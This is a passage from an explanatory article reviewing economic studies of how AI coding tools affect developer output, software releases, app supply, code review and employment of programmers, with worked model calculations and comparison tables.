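People might also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI. These developers' commits eventually settled about 23 per cent higher, so busy periods could explain part of AI's measured effect but probably not most of it.

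### What an elasticity of 0.25 means

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with people's effort. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between these two inputs at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions, so more of one adds little without more of the other. Similarly, a bicycle factory with twice as many frames can't make many more bicycles unless it also gets more wheels.

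In the model, if the output of one stage rises by a factor of *A*, the output of the next rises by a factor of (0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. The 0.75 means that a 1 per cent increase at one stage adds about 0.75 per cent at the next. For autocomplete, the calculation goes like this:

1. Lines of code rise by 228 per cent, so *A* is 3.28 and *A*⁻³ is 0.028.
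2. The bracket comes to 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271.
3. Raising 0.271 to the power −1/3 gives 1.54, so developers should edit 54 per cent more files. The measured increase was 51 per cent.
4. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives a 30 per cent rise in commits, and further rounds give 19 per cent for pull requests, 13 per cent for projects and 9 per cent for releases.

The measured increases for those last four stages were 36, 11, 14 and 10 per cent, so the model fits fairly well. It also implies an extreme form of the slow-gains view, in which even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 per cent, hardly more than autocomplete did.

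But agents raised output by more than the formula predicts for a tool that only writes code. It predicts 32 per cent more commits, 20 per cent more pull requests and 9 per cent more releases. The actual increases for agents working with a developer were 109, 65 and 20 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing changes for review. By 2025, then, AI was doing some of the work that autocomplete had left to people in 2022.

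Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of 0.25 from the 2022 data alone, so it describes autocomplete. They fitted two numbers to five results and assumed that both were the same at every stage. They also assumed that people put the same effort into the later stages as before, although a developer who saves time on coding could spend it on testing. They call the estimate suggestive. It is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for tasks in the whole economy but is too rough to confirm their figure.

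### New apps that few people use

The expansion view also requires customers who want the extra software. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in three large app stores up to spring 2026:

- New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026.
- New Android apps had been declining for years and reached 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered to about 60,000.
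- New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

Total use of the new products didn't rise. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months, and the totals stayed level or fell in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent.

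This is some evidence against the expansion view, but we can infer little from it about most paid programming. Many developers write software for a single employer or client, and app stores don't count that software. People also have limited time for apps, so a better one may replace an old one. Three months may be too short for users to find a good product.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

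*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The company paid for as much AI as they wanted. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and later Claude Code.

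Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He et al. linked a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI by comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and may have come from other uses of AI, such as automatic reviewers, or from something else. Two stricter methods gave an average effect of only 14 to 18 per cent from adopting AI, though He et al. think these methods miss gains that build up with use.

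A developer can meet a target for pull requests by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues didn't measure the value of the added code. In the GitHub data, a much larger increase in pull requests came with only 30 per cent more releases, so this company's customers probably didn't get twice as many improvements.

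The heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing, although more productive people may just use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects the company had started since 2022. The rise in older projects was 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. Woodward's clients had a similar problem in the 1980s, when maintaining old programs cancelled out the gains from new programming languages.

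AI also cost more as people used it more. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request. That is cheap compared with an engineer's salary. He et al. warn that conditions at this company were unusually favourable, so its results are closer to an upper limit than an average.

### Practice or better models

The productivity gains from earlier business software grew over time as firms adapted to it. If AI follows the same pattern, its effects should continue to spread slowly. If the gains come from better models instead, output could jump at many firms in the same month.

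He and colleagues found that developers gained more as their total use of AI grew. But developers who used AI didn't pull further ahead of those who didn't after any of three new models came out between September 2025 and February 2026. By the end, only 36 developers worked without AI, too few for a precise comparison. The average gain also changed little after the first month of use, which doesn't look like steady learning. It was a factor of 1.32 after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine.

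Demirer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by studying people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The effect on their commits levelled off during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The first users of autocomplete in 2022 had just as long to practise, but their model stayed the same and so did their gains. This comparison suggests that better models, rather than practice, explain the rise, although autocomplete is so simple that there may have been little to learn.

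### Coders' jobs after ChatGPT

Crane and Soto, who work at the Federal Reserve, studied how American employment changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They defined *coders* as workers in the occupations where programming matters most, according to official ratings. The group includes software developers, programmers and database administrators, and makes up about 3.7 per cent of the workforce.

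The number of coders grew by about 4.8 per cent a year before ChatGPT and by only about 1 per cent a year afterwards. The industries that employ them may have caused some of this slowdown. Interest rates rose in 2022, and people spent less online once the pandemic eased. Crane and Soto therefore built a comparison from the coders' own industries:

1. For each month, they found what share of coders worked in each industry.
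2. They measured how fast the number of other workers in that industry was growing.
3. They averaged those growth rates, giving more weight to industries with more coders.
4. They compared the result with the actual growth in coders.

Suppose 60 per cent of coders work in software firms, where the number of other staff grows by 4 per cent, and 40 per cent work in banks, where it grows by 1 per cent. If the number of coders kept pace with other staff, it would grow by 2.8 per cent. If it grows by only 1 per cent, the missing 1.8 percentage points come from something that affects coders but not their colleagues.

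Coding employment grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly than the comparison before ChatGPT, and about 4 points more slowly afterwards. Crane and Soto's main result is this change of roughly 3 points, which over three years amounts to about 500,000 fewer coding jobs than would otherwise have existed. They don't claim that AI removed 500,000 jobs from the economy, because many of the people who would have held those jobs probably found other work, some of it in jobs that now involve programming.

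Crane and Soto checked the method by applying it to older occupations, mostly between 1980 and the early 2010s. The method should show a gap where technology took over an occupation's tasks, and little gap where a whole industry grew or shrank.

| Pattern | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Grew more slowly than their industries | Bank tellers, bookkeepers, telephone operators, data entry keyers |
| Mostly followed their industries | Sewing machine operators, petroleum engineers, pharmacists, guards |
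| Grew faster than their industries | Paralegals, programmers of computer-controlled machine tools |

These results agree with what economists already believed about each occupation, which is reassuring, but Crane and Soto chose examples with well-known histories. The teller example also shows a limit of the method. Tellers fell behind the rest of the banking workforce partly because cash machines helped that workforce grow. Similarly, if AI helps software firms expand and hire more sales staff, coders will fall behind the rest of those firms' workforce even if none of them has lost a job to AI.

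Other problems could affect the estimate more directly:

- From 2022, American firms had to spread the tax deduction for research spending, which usually includes developers' pay, over several years. This made coders more expensive than their colleagues.
- The gap became wide only in the middle of 2024, yet a statistical test dates the break to June 2022, before ChatGPT.
- When Crane and Soto made the group of coders larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.
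- Coders' average pay showed no break in 2022, although a shift towards older, better-paid staff could hide one.

Bessen's count of software developers alone also grew by about 5.5 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release, so the result depends heavily on which jobs count as coding. The slowdown looks real, and the comparison makes it unlikely that weak industries explain all of it, but the evidence that AI caused it is weaker.

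### Layoffs, young workers and Denmark

Employers can react to AI before it saves them any labour. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent had made large cuts because of AI they already used. Crane and Soto point out that a firm might stop hiring now to avoid layoffs later. Some of the slowdown in coding jobs may therefore reflect what managers expected from AI, and that part could reverse if they were wrong.

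Narayanan and Kapoor examined news stories about software layoffs that companies or the press blamed on AI, and found another explanation each time. For example, the payments company Block credited AI when it announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies gain little by ticking the box, so this is weak evidence. The count would also miss jobs that firms never filled, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effect to appear.

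If firms mainly cut hiring, young people should be affected first. Crane and Soto cite a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 12 per cent in the jobs most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had data on individual firms, so they could allow for a bad year at a particular employer.

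Crane and Soto convert that result into about 475,000 jobs, close to their own figure of 500,000. The match means little, because the first figure covers young people in many occupations and the second covers coders of all ages. The study of young workers also measured a gap between groups, which would widen if older workers gained jobs.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found in 2025 that generative AI had had little effect on wages or employment in Denmark. Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones. The Danish and American results could also both be right, since losses among a small group of new graduates may not show up in an average across all workers. The 2025 studies came too early to show much about agents.

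### How much human work is left

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes. Snap's chief executive put the share at 65 per cent in April 2026. At the company He and colleagues studied, staff marked about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored by the end of the study, using a label whose rules the researchers couldn't check. Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of the work left to people. A developer might spend a morning explaining a change to an agent and an afternoon checking it, and the company would still count every line as AI's. Narayanan and Kapoor cite one set of records in which open-source developers saved only 44 per cent of the code that agents produced.

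Code review gives better evidence, because companies record who checked each change. He et al. found that at one company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
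| With an automatic AI review | 19% | 84% |

So people did less checking for each change. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones still fell slightly, which suggests that they weren't letting more faults through. This kind of evidence would show the remaining work shrinking, and it comes from a stage that supporters of the slow-gains view expect people to keep doing.

This evidence is still thin. Reversals reveal obvious mistakes but not code that is hard to maintain or that nobody understands. AI-authored pull requests also took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from first human review to approval, probably because reviewers were overloaded. The study covers only checking, so it doesn't show whether people spent less time deciding what to build.

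### Books and pictures

Two studies that Demirer and colleagues cite found similar growth in the supply of other creative work. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new books on Amazon tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. Unlike the new apps, these books benefited consumers overall, because many of them each had a few readers. Goldberg and Lam (2026) found that AI greatly increased the supply of images on a stock image website, and that the new images took sales from existing artists.

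The pictures are a reason for caution about the expansion view. Cheaper production can greatly increase output and still leave established workers worse off, if customers buy about as much as before and newcomers supply a larger share of it. Neither case is a close guide to accounting or engineering, though, because authors and artists mostly sell finished works to strangers, while accountants and engineers usually work for a client.

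### Results that would separate the four views

Each view can explain part of this evidence and has trouble with another part.

| View | Supporting evidence | Awkward evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion | The number of coders is still growing, and developers publish more apps | Growth in coding jobs has slowed, and total use of new apps hasn't risen |
| Replacement | Coders have fallen behind their colleagues, and young people have lost ground in exposed jobs | Coders' pay shows no clear drop, and few layoffs trace back to AI |
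| Slow gains | Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by 30 per cent | Agents raised releases about twice as much as autocomplete had |
| Break | Agents help with later stages, and AI now does much of the code review at one firm | Most of the gain in coding still disappears before release |

The output data best support the slow-gains view, but they cover only the tools of 2022 to early 2026. Demirer and colleagues could repeat their study with developers who adopted agents in late 2026. If commits rose by 300 per cent and releases still rose by only about 30 per cent, human work would still limit projects as much as before. If releases rose by 200 per cent instead, the break view would look much stronger. The researchers would also need to record working hours and check that developers hadn't just started publishing smaller releases.

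To choose between the expansion and replacement views, economists need to know how much sales respond to lower prices. In Bessen's formula, the predicted change in employment depends on that response and on the measure of productivity used. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, a 30 per cent rise in finished software per developer would cut employment by about 12 per cent, and a 180 per cent rise would cut it by 40 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, employment would rise by 30 or 180 per cent. A forecast that used commits when releases were the right measure would therefore be badly wrong, whether employment rose or fell.

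Contract software firms would be a good place to look, because they employ at least a third of American coders. If their orders grow but the number of coders falls, AI is replacing labour faster than demand is growing.

Vacancies could show whether hiring slowed recently because AI saved labour or only because firms expected it to. Firms that stopped hiring too early would fall behind on their work and have to advertise again, probably for junior as well as senior staff. If AI had saved labour, firms could go on producing more software without filling those jobs.
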